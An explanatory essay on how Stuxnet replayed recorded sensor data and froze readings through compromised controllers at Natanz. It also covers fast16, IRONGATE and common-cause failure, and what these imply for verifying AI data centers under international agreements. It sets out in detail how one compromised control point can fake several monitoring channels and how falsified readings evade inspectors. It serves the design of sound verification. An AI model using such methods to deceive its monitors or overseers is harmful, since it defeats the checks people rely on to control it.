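# Stuxnet and the faking of several monitoring channels through one compromised system

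## When do several readings count as independent evidence?

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. It took over industrial controllers and supplied recordings of normal readings while it closed valves on the centrifuges. The readings from many sensors all indicated normal operation because they passed through controllers that the worm had taken over.

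People judge most large machines by their instruments, so the same problem can arise outside enrichment plants, and it may matter for AI data centers. Researchers are working out how one country could check what another is computing, and some of their proposals rely on physical readings. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists power draw, thermal emissions and network bandwidth as clues to what goes on inside a data center. If all three fit an innocent account, an inspector may still have fewer than three independent pieces of evidence, depending on how each reading gets from the building to the inspector. A monitoring channel is therefore defined here as one kind of reading together with its whole path from the physical quantity to the reader.

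### The path of a reading

In a building's cooling system, a sensor in the pipe measures the water's temperature. The sensor's electrical resistance changes with heat, so its output is a voltage. A converter turns the voltage into a number, which goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as valves and motors. If the water is too warm, the PLC speeds up a pump. The PLC also sends the number over a network to a control server, which stores it and displays it on an operator's screen.

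Operators watch and supervise an industrial process in this way through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists pipelines, water systems, power grids and railways among the users of SCADA. In one of the guide's examples, the control center requests new values from its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The related term telemetry refers in industry to sending measurements over a distance, while in computing it usually means measurements that equipment reports about itself, such as a chip's own figure for its power draw.

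Nobody at the screen sees the water. Each stage receives only what the stage before it hands on, so the displayed value is a chain of functions:

displayed value = f₅(f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))))

Here x is the true temperature, f₁ the sensor, f₂ the converter, f₃ the PLC, f₄ the network, and f₅ the server with its screen. Suppose somebody replaces f₃ with a program that outputs 31 °C whatever its input. The screen then shows 31 °C at any value of x, even if the sensor is excellent and freshly calibrated. Control of one stage is therefore enough to replace everything that later stages would have received from the earlier ones.

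The effect also depends on where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who alters only the operator's screen leaves the programmable logic controller (PLC) with true readings, so its automatic responses still work. An attacker who tampers with a sensor deceives both the PLC and the operator, but only about one quantity. The PLC is the attractive target because many sensors feed it and everything downstream depends on it. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner explains that a PLC's program usually works on a copy of the sensor inputs held in memory, called the "process image", and that other code on the same PLC can overwrite this copy. The legitimate program then runs normally on false inputs.

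A device, program or key holder able to alter several monitoring channels at once is a shared control point. Examples include the PLC, the control server and anyone who holds the cryptographic keys used to authenticate the readings. Signing the data is a common remedy. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends digital signatures or similar codes for control messages in its entry on this kind of deception, *Manipulation of View* (2020). But a signature protects a reading only from the moment it is signed. If the PLC signs the readings and its program falsifies them, the false values arrive with valid signatures. The entry also recommends checking the data over a separate communications channel, which helps only to the extent that the channel bypasses the compromised stage.

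### Independent errors

Several readings count as independent evidence when their errors are independent, meaning that whatever makes one channel false does not change the chance that another is false. Accurate readings from one site should still rise and fall together. Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws ends up as heat, so a power meter and a thermometer on the same servers will roughly track each other, and an inspector would worry if they did not.

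Suppose an inspector relies on three channels, and a cheat has a 10% chance of faking each one undetected. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no real site.) If the channels are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now send the three through one controller, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the cheat has taken it over, in which case all three readings are false at once. In the other 95% of cases the earlier sum applies:

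0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

That is about 5.1%, some fifty times higher.

If each of n channels has probability p of being successfully faked, and the controller they share has probability c of being compromised, the probability that all of them are faked is c + (1 − c)pⁿ. Adding channels shrinks pⁿ quickly but doesn't change c. A fourth channel through the same controller lowers the total from 5.1% to 5.0%, while halving the risk at the controller lowers it to 2.6%, so an inspector with money for only one improvement should spend it on securing the controller.

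Testing the channels one at a time would not reveal that they can fail together. Each channel now fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, which is 14.5%. An analyst who measured that figure for each channel and multiplied the three would put the chance of all three failing at 0.3%, about seventeen times too low. With the shared controller, if the inspector learns that one channel was false, there is a 35% chance that the other two were false as well, compared with 1% for independent channels.

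Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that several failures with one shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry led the work on it, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975. Software made the problem more pressing because copies of a program share its mistakes. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) sets out a way to look for such weaknesses in computer-based reactor protection. Engineers often summarise the problem with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the example above, it is 0.05 out of 0.145, or about a third.

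Systems built separately can still make the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites the classic test of "N-version programming", in which teams write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. The experimenters rejected the assumption that the mistakes were independent. The paper also cites a newer finding that nine language models acting as judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

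An inspector can borrow only so much from safety engineering, because its beta factors describe accidents such as floods and software bugs, whereas an attacker looks for the component that many others depend on. NIST notes that SCADA systems usually have considerable redundancy, but warns that this may not be enough against a malicious attack. Three thermometers in one pipe guard against one of them drifting, but they count as only one independent reading if the PLC they all report through is compromised.

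### AI data centers, hosts and verifiers

An AI data center houses one or more clusters of AI chips. The chips sit in servers, each of which typically also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that reads the server's sensors and manages the server independently of its main processor. The facility also has power distribution, cooling, a network that connects the chips, and links to the outside world. According to NIST, a single building automation system may control a building's cooling, electrical supply, fire protection and door access, so seemingly unrelated readings can pass through the same software.

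States might want to look inside because restraint is hard to sustain on trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, since it could fall behind. The rules could require safety tests before a model's release, or a halt to work on a dangerous one. Many proposals tie these duties to an amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, so all computing beyond it needs checking.

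One way to check is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, an outside party confirms the entries, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days give 7.2 million chip-hours. If confirmed work explains 7 million of them, the dispute is about what somebody could have done with the other 200,000. The register alone cannot settle how much the chips did in total, so someone has to estimate it using physical readings.

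The host owns and runs the data center, and the verifier checks whether the host keeps to the agreement. (Baker and colleagues, like most of this literature, call the host the "Prover".) The host may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear material.

All this is still some way from practice. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system would not involve inspecting data centers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how each country might check whether the other is keeping its commitments, but say that the mechanisms vary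 in maturity.

### A deceived owner and a deceiving owner

At Natanz an outsider deceived the plant's owner. The operators wanted true readings, and they could have fitted another gauge to a pipe or removed a controller and examined its program, but they had no reason to suspect the instruments.

Under an AI agreement, the suspected deceiver may own the equipment. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced states. Such a host does not need to break in, because it already administers the controllers, holds the keys and employs the technicians. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and records of memory traffic all take their readings from chips that the operator controls.

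The 5% in the example was the chance that an outsider gets into a shared controller. But when the host owns that controller and has decided to cheat, c is close to 1, and so is c + (1 − c)pⁿ, however many channels there are. The host must still make the false readings agree with one another and with anything the verifier can observe directly, and the work this takes may stop the host from cheating.

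Unlike the staff at Natanz, the verifier of an AI agreement can inspect only what the agreement allows. Even an honest host will want to keep much closed, since model weights and code are among its most valuable secrets. But the verifier is suspicious from the start, which the Natanz staff were not, and can negotiate for access before the agreement begins. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can itself count against a party, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. An honest host also benefits from instruments it could not have faked, because those are the ones a rival will believe.

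Arms control has used both the inspected party's instruments and the inspector's. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, each side had to share almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with the playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. The nuclear safeguards system, by contrast, collects encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. It also uses material accounts, on-site inspections, environmental samples and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a plant's control system can hardly alter a satellite image. AI has no equivalent so far. The same paper describes a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, but the scheme's designers judge the highest levels not yet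 feasible.

### Sensors, data paths and owners

Two channels can have separate sensors, data paths or owners, and they may be separate in one respect while sharing another. Software engineering has a comparable rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the IEEE standard for independent verification requires all three of technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. The paper adds that independence has to be measured between the two parties and that an organisation chart is not enough to establish it.

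Some arrangements that a data center might have:

| Two readings | Sensors | Data paths | Owners | What could still mislead about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power sensor and a thermometer wired to one PLC | Separate | Shared | Shared | One change to the PLC's program |
| A building power meter and the servers' own power sensors, on different networks | Separate | Separate | Shared | One decision by the host, carried out twice |
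| The host's meter and the verifier's meter, both fed by one current sensor | Shared | Separate | Separate beyond the sensor | Tampering with that sensor |
| The host's meter and a verifier's meter with its own sensor and its own link out | Separate | Separate | Separate | A supply cable that bypasses both |

The building meter and the server sensors are the pair most likely to be mistaken for independent evidence. They look independent on a wiring diagram, and they are independent when the concern is a burglar or a broken part, but the host organisation can order changes to both. To fake the readings, it would still have to falsify two systems and keep them consistent, which takes more effort and means more people know.

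Separately owned sensors may not give independent readings if they share a data path. If a verifier's thermometer reports through the host's building controller, the verifier receives only what that controller passes on. If the thermometer signs its readings with a key that only the verifier holds, the host can't alter them in transit unnoticed, but it can still delay or block them, or cool the air around the sensor.

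A safety instrumented system brings an industrial process to a safe state when readings cross set limits. According to NIST, engineers historically kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary control system. Some modern versions communicate with the control system, and some vendors sell the two as a single device. Exchanging information helps the operator, but it may also create a shared control point between systems that used to be separate.

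Baker and colleagues describe their six proposed layers of verification as "largely independent", but each pair of layers still needs to be checked for shared sensors, paths and owners. Even a meter that the verifier owns sits in the host's building, as the host's own instruments do. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that nobody can forge the trace from the verifier's power meter.

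## How did Stuxnet show a normal plant while damaging it?

Stuxnet contained two attack routines, aimed at two different controllers at Natanz. The older one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but it went unrecognised for years. The later one, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Operators would have seen normal readings during either attack, but the two routines produced them differently. Many accounts say the later routine used a technique that only the older one appears to have used.

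Langner's consultancy and the security company Symantec did most of the published analysis, working mainly from the code. Langner also studied photographs and Iranian television footage of the plant, which showed the control-room screens in some detail.

### The cascade and its protection system

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, which partly separates the lighter uranium needed for fission from the heavier kind. Each machine separates only a little, so plants pipe many of them together into a cascade. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) describes each cascade at Natanz as 164 IR-1 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages. Gas enters at stage 10, and the enriched gas, or product, moves towards one end while the depleted gas, or tails, moves towards the other.

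The IR-1 centrifuge was an old design that broke often, and Iran kept its cascades running by isolating the failing machines. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves, on its feed, product and tails pipes, which closed when the machine began to shake. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the valves had to close within milliseconds because a crashing rotor turns its kinetic energy into heat, and the pulse of hot gas can wreck other centrifuges along the pipes.

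Isolating several machines in one stage raised the pressure in those that remained, so Iran fitted each stage with an exhaust valve that could release gas into a dump system. Each stage had a separate pressure controller that opened the valve when its sensor showed too high a pressure. The valve attack used the isolation valves to raise the pressure and kept the exhaust valves from relieving it.

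A fairly small rise in pressure would have been dangerous. The institute estimates that the pressure at the rotor wall of an IR-1 is 20 to 30 torr and that the gas turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. A fivefold increase would bring the pressure to 100 to 150 torr. Solid deposits on the wall can unbalance or overload the rotor. Langner puts the threshold lower, at about 100 millibar (75 torr), which would leave even less margin.

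### The valve attack

A large Siemens controller, the S7-417, ran the protection system. According to Langner, one such controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Like other PLCs, it repeated a short cycle. It wrote the previous cycle's results to its outputs, copied its inputs into an area of memory called the process image, and ran its program on that copy.

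Normally the controller's operating system does this copying. Langner found that Stuxnet turned off the automatic copying and copied the values with its own code. Most of the time the code passed values on unchanged, so the plant behaved as designed. During an attack it wrote recorded values into the process image and kept the legitimate program's commands from reaching the valves. The program kept checking pressures and valve positions, but the values it read were normal, so the operators' screens looked normal and any software alarm that used the same values stayed silent.

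McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues (2013), in *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's study of the 2007 version, divide the attack into eight states:

| State | What the code did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waited for steady operation | About 30 days |
| 1 | Recorded the controller's inputs | 21 snapshots, one second apart |
| 2 | Began the replay and closed valves on most centrifuges | Not given |
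| 3 | Reopened valves at one end of a single cascade to get a low pressure reading | Not given |
| 4 | Waited for the pressure to rise | Up to about two hours |
| 5 | Opened most of a further group of "auxiliary" valves | About three minutes |
| 6 | Continued the replay and blocked any change to the devices | About seven minutes |
| 7 | Cleared its data and returned to state 0 | Not given |

The long wait made the recording more convincing, because a replay of normal operation works best if the plant was steady when the code recorded it and operators expect it to stay steady. Among other conditions, the code required most pressures to be within an expected range and every cascade to be out of service or to have run for at least three days. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, unless the cascades' combined running time exceeded 297 days.

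Each snapshot captured the controller's whole input area at one moment, so the replayed pressures and valve positions agreed with each other as well as they had in the real plant. The attackers therefore did not need to model how the readings depended on each other. The recording also preserved small fluctuations that a fixed number would have lacked. In a two-hour attack, the 21-second loop would have run about 350 times, so data stored every second would have repeated the same short sequence. No public account suggests that anybody at Natanz looked for such a pattern.

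For some of the false values, the code used a normal operating pressure it had stored separately in state 2 and, later in the attack, the low reading from state 3. If it failed to capture a normal pressure, it skipped state 3 and used default values its programmers had written in.

The recording was 21 seconds long, according to Langner's 2013 report and Symantec's analyses of both the incomplete code in the 2010 version and the complete code from 2007. An early analysis by Langner in 2010 gave a length of up to 15 seconds, which he appears to have corrected later.

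With the replay running, the code isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. McDonald and colleagues give the numbers for each stage:

| Stage | Centrifuges | Isolated | Share isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 8 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 9 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
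| 10 (feed) | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 12 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 13 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 14 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Gas kept entering at stage 10, but the closed stages at both ends blocked its usual exits, so pressure built up in the 54 centrifuges that were still open. Within each stage, the code started at a random centrifuge and worked along the row, so different attacks affected different centrifuges.

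The waiting period ended when pressure near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or when a time limit ran out. Langner infers from this close monitoring that the attackers wanted to avoid a catastrophe. If hundreds of centrifuges under one controller had failed together, the engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Repeated stress would instead make rotors break early, which would draw less suspicion because the plant's rotors already broke for other reasons.

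### The separate pressure controllers

False values in the S7-417's memory could not by themselves keep the exhaust valves shut, because each valve had its own pressure controller. The controller received a signal directly from its sensor and would have opened the valve as the real pressure rose.

Langner infers that Stuxnet defeated these controllers by changing their calibration, which sets the rule g for converting a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure:

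pressure = g(signal)

If the S7-417 could send new calibration data, the malicious code could replace g with a rule that converted every sensor signal to a normal pressure reading. The sensor would still respond correctly to the gas, and the pressure controller would still follow its own program, but the exhaust valve would never open.

The same method would have worked on six more sensors at the cascade's feed, product and tails connections. Without it, the blocked flow would have caused those sensors to show abnormal pressures, close the main feed valves and set off an alarm. Langner infers this from the attack code, which handles 21 such devices per cascade and whose numbers for the last six match the plant's numbering.

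Langner presents this as an assumption "with some uncertainty left". The model of pressure controller he identified in photographs has no built-in connection to the plant's control network, so he must also assume that a converter linked the two. McDonald and colleagues do not mention recalibration. In their account, the code ended its wait when the pressure near the feed stage rose far enough, which required at least one true pressure reading. It is unclear where that reading came from if the code had decalibrated every stage sensor. Langner suggests that the condition of the centrifuges, most likely measured by their vibration sensors, determined when the code stopped, which would not require a true pressure reading.

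If the inference is right, one S7-417 could change the settings of 21 pressure controllers, so they all depended on it even though they had their own sensors. Tracing the path of each reading would not have revealed this dependence. An inspector would also have had to check which devices could reconfigure which others.

The two teams also disagree about the "auxiliary" valves that the code opened in state 5. McDonald and colleagues describe up to 25 valves per cascade that control gas flow into or out of a stage or the whole cascade. Langner replied that the first fifteen are the exhaust valves. On a control-room screen filmed in 2010, arrows beside several of them point from the centrifuges into a separate collecting pipe. The Institute for Science and International Security likewise places most of the 25 on the dump line.

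Langner's reading is better supported because it draws on pictures of the plant as well as the code. It also gives state 5 a plausible purpose, since opening the exhaust valves would empty the gas into the dump tanks and relieve the pressure before the true readings returned to the screens.

### The rotor-speed attack

The later routine attacked a smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315. One of these set the rotor speeds for a whole cascade through frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies for the motors. Langner gives the normal speed as 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The code raised it to 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes and then restored it. About a month later, it commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm and then speed back up, which took fifty minutes in all. As an IR-1 speeds up or slows down, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly and can break.

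In the common account of Stuxnet, operators saw recorded data while the malware damaged the plant. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to the US Congress, the journalist Kim Zetter (2025) says both versions of Stuxnet recorded normal operation for weeks and then fed the data to the monitoring stations. The same account appears in academic work. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, writes that operators saw sensor recordings from weeks before while the malware manipulated the rotors' speed.

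Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that its attack on centrifuge speed replayed recorded inputs. By his analysis, only the valve attack did this, and the method would not have worked on the smaller controller that the speed attack targeted. Zetter's account of the valve attack also needs a correction on timing. Stuxnet waited for a month before an attack, then recorded inputs for 21 seconds.

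The rotor-speed routine used a simpler method. Its code sat at the start of the controller's main program, and during an attack it ended each cycle before the legitimate code could run. The legitimate code read speeds from the frequency converters and stored them in memory, so a SCADA program reading the speed from the controller would have received the last value stored before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. Pressure at Natanz needed constant adjustment, so operators would have been more likely to notice a frozen pressure reading.

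The 2011 edition of Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* agrees with most of this. It gives the speeds as 1,410 and 2 hertz, or 84,600 and 120 rpm, and also says that Stuxnet halted the original code during the sabotage. But it says that Stuxnet recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software, which contradicts Langner's account that the screens showed only old values from memory.

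The two claims are partly about different parts of the system. Langner denies that the controller replayed its inputs, whereas Symantec describes a playback in the altered Windows software that carried data between the controller and the screen. Symantec's dossier does not explain how this playback worked, and it calls the purpose of some of the functions involved obscure. Langner's explanation requires no playback and follows from a step that both teams found in the code, so it is better supported as an account of the controller. It does not rule out a second deception on the computers. It is also uncertain whether WinCC monitored the rotors at Natanz, because Langner could not find it on any screen in the footage.

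The confusion is understandable because the version found in 2010 still carried the older valve code, so researchers discovered the replay and the speed changes in the same malware. Symantec judged this valve code to be unfinished and inactive, because a missing function prevented its installation. Langner disputed this in February 2011, but he wrote in his 2013 report that the valve routine no longer ran.

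### What Stuxnet left unfaked

The rotor-speed attack did not interfere with the protection system, which had its own controllers and vibration sensors. If rotors broke, that system would have isolated them and shown them as grey dots on its screen. The operators would have seen the damage but not the true speed that caused it, because the speed readings were false. But grey dots were common at Natanz. Two are visible on a screen in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008.

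Langner argues that staff in the cascade hall could also have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again, had they taken off their protective headsets. If WinCC was in use, Stuxnet would have started the attack on up to six cascades together, making the change easier to hear. The change in speed may have been smaller than he supposes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought that the rotors might lose less than 200 hertz before the code restored their speed, though a 200-hertz drop would still have lowered their frequency by nearly a fifth.

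Stuxnet also left a clue in network traffic. In Langner's laboratory, a computer running WinCC and infected with Stuxnet queried the controller every five seconds for data that did not belong to the legitimate program. He thought no control-system specialist could miss this traffic, but someone would have had to capture it. A member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010.

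Stuxnet also interfered with what would have been the obvious check, reading the controller's program. Engineers read and loaded programs from a computer running Siemens software, and the worm had replaced the component that communicated with the controller. According to Symantec, an engineer who asked for an infected block of code received a clean copy, and the worm infected new versions on their way to the controller. Inspecting the code therefore depended on compromised software, as the readings did, though an engineer could have avoided that software by using a clean computer.

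Stuxnet could not hide the broken machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras at the plant's doors to guard against the diversion of nuclear material. Warrick, in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (2011), reports that the cameras recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment, and that inspectors later came to look at each item. The footage did not pass through the plant's controllers, and the plant's owner did not run the cameras. But the inspectors who examined the centrifuges could not tell why the machines had failed.

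### How many centrifuges did it destroy?

Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. They relied on the IAEA's quarterly reports, which showed trouble in one module of 18 cascades. Twelve of these cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades, and those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges in total.

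The reports show that machines were out of use, not that they were broken. Warrick's article supports the lower figure more directly. In it, two European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the number of broken machines removed from the plant at 900 to 1,000. Iranian officials told the agency that they were replacing centrifuges that had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing.

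It is harder to establish whether Stuxnet was responsible, but some evidence suggests it was. The code restored rotors to 1,064 hertz, and in 2008 an official who followed the Iranian programme had given that figure as the IR-1's nominal frequency. The code's top setting of 1,410 hertz was close to the speed at which the rotor tube would fly apart. The timing also fits, since the earliest known build of the rotor-speed version dates from June 2009. In November 2010, Ahmadinejad acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

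Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) also noted that the valve code stored its inputs as six groups of 164, and that six cascades hold 984 centrifuges, close to the estimated loss. This match is weak evidence, because the losses came when the rotor-speed version was in use, and the valve routine no longer ran in that version.

IR-1 centrifuges also broke without sabotage, and officials close to the IAEA estimated that up to 10% failed each year. A bad batch of parts could have caused a cluster of failures, although Albright and colleagues doubted that such a batch would have run well for so long first. They also found no confirmation that the plant used either make of frequency converter that the code looked for before attacking. Langner adds that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*,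 calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Iran may even have benefited on balance.

Production figures are also inconclusive. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell below 4,000 around the start of 2010 and recovered to about 6,000 within about a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011). Yet the plant made enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before. Diplomats told Warrick that the plant's managers were determined to keep any drop in output from appearing in the agency's reports. Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation for the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, but nobody has published evidence from the machines or controllers proving it.

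There is no agreed figure for how many centrifuges the valve attack destroyed. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated in 2013 that each attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges per cascade, about 18%, or as many as 54 if the main product and tails valves had also closed. It noted that up to 20% of centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, but incompetent operation could account for that. Enrichment per centrifuge also fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, which might reflect crashed machines still included in the official totals.

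The institute treats these signs as preliminary, and McDonald and colleagues say that the attack's success remains unknown. This is in large part because the attack was designed to shorten the lives of machines that already failed often, so the machines it broke would have looked like the plant's ordinary losses. The attackers later changed their method, which suggests that the results disappointed them, but Langner points out that they may simply have wanted to try something new.

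### How the worm came to light

*The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) is an interview with Sergey Ulasen, who worked for VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, when Stuxnet was discovered in 2010. A customer in Iran had reported Windows computers that crashed and restarted for no apparent reason. Ulasen suspected a bad configuration or a conflict between programs until he learned that freshly installed machines on the same network had the same fault. After gaining remote access to an infected computer, he and his colleagues found the malware and saw that it exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried a stolen digital certificate.

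His account does not mention plant readings. After the company published its findings, another researcher, Frank Boldewin, connected the worm to Siemens's SCADA software, which controls industrial equipment. Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* that IAEA inspectors had noticed an unprecedented rate of centrifuge failures in January 2010, five months before the Belarusian investigation, which she calls a "seemingly unrelated" event. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iranian vigilance had caught the virus at its target, but no published evidence shows how.

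Zetter attributes Stuxnet's discovery to the many ways of spreading that the attackers added to the later version, which carried it far beyond Natanz. The 2007 version spread only through Siemens project files and looked much like a legitimate engineering package to antivirus software. Researchers identified it in 2013, using what they had learned from its successor. Langner thinks they might never have found the valve attack without the later version.

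## Has one compromised system hidden an attack anywhere else?

Apart from Stuxnet's valve attack, no published case shows one compromised system faking several physical readings together at a working plant. A research prototype called Harvey came closest, but it ran only in a laboratory. Attackers have falsified data or disabled safety functions in several other places. Those cases are informative because each threatened a different check, such as repeating a calculation on a second computer or relying on an automatic shutdown.

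### fast16 and the second computer

fast16 is malware that altered the results of engineering simulations. Its main components date from the summer of 2005, but the first public analysis, SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026), appeared in April 2026. SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

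The simulation program used an engineer's description of a design, rather than sensor readings, to calculate how the design would behave. fast16 changed the program's code as the computer loaded it, so that some of the calculated numbers were wrong.

SentinelLABS points out that repeating the calculation on a separate computer would have exposed the error, provided that the second computer was uninfected. But fast16 was a worm that copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a colleague's computer would probably have given the same wrong answer, even though it had its own processor and its own copy of the software.

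A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes, materials and explosions. The malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and it began making its main changes when the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium gets that dense only when an implosion compresses it, so Symantec concludes that the target was nuclear weapons research.

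In one of the LS-DYNA attacks, fast16 multiplied the calculated stress, which here represents the pressure in the uranium, by a factor m. This factor fell in a straight line from 1 at a density of 30 to 0.01 at a density of 60:

m(ρ) = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 31 the pressure is 3.3% too low, and at 33 it is 9.9% too low. The error grows smoothly, so a graph would show no sudden step. Simulations that did not meet the conditions gave correct results, so an engineer who tested the software by simulating a car crash with a known result would have found nothing wrong.

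Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from April, had already described the same shape, with true values up to a threshold, then a sloping section, then a constant. It suggested that the malware distorted simulations of how materials bend and break. But the unexplained numbers it found in the malware's settings fit Symantec's account better. They include 60 and 48, which Symantec lists among the densities used to set the slope, and 19, which is close to uranium's ordinary density.

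It is less clear what the engineers saw. According to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article on Kim Zetter's news site Zero Day, the false pressures would have persuaded them that a working design had failed. David Albright, whose institute also studied the losses at Natanz, told the site that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. By the formula above, the reduction passes 5% at a density of about 31.5, so it stays that small only over a narrow range of densities.

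Symantec does not settle what effect the malware had. Its researchers say that changing one output can make it inconsistent with values that depend on it, which an expert might notice. In their test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it should have, which could make a design look better than it was. They also found signs that users had noticed a problem. The malware covers up to ten versions of the software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The users may have gone back to the older version hoping for better results, which would mean that they saw the anomaly and blamed the software.

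Nobody has identified a site infected with fast16. Albright thinks the target was Iran's weapons programme, though he does not rule out North Korea or Syria. Apart from the succession of software versions, the main evidence that it was actually used is a file in a set of tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017. The file lists fast16 among the programs that the agency's operators might come across, with an instruction to carry on.

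That file also led to the discovery. Someone uploaded a sample of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019, and he and Vitaly Kamluk worked out its purpose years later with the help of AI. SentinelLABS reported that even in 2026, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main program, and with limited confidence.

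### IRONGATE and Harvey

IRONGATE, which the security company FireEye described in 2016, replayed recorded data as Stuxnet's valve attack had done, but it did so by replacing a software component that carried data between the PLC and the monitoring program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet-like Irongate Malware Emerges to Threaten Critical Infrastructure* reports that it recorded five seconds of normal traffic and replayed this to the operator's screen while sending altered data to the PLC. The PLC's program could stay intact, so a second screen with its own connection to the PLC might have shown what was really happening.

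Siemens confirmed that IRONGATE worked only in a simulated environment and not against its operational control systems. FireEye concluded that it was a test, a proof of concept or research. Robert M. Lee, an industrial security specialist, agreed with the researchers that it was not technically advanced and warned against hype. The researchers had found it while studying programs packaged with a particular software tool. According to Bonderud (2016), two samples had been on VirusTotal since 2014 without anyone flagging them as malicious.

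A recording's weakness is that it does not respond to the operator. If an operator lowers a generator's output from 100 to 80 megawatts, the recording still shows 100, and the operator starts to wonder why.

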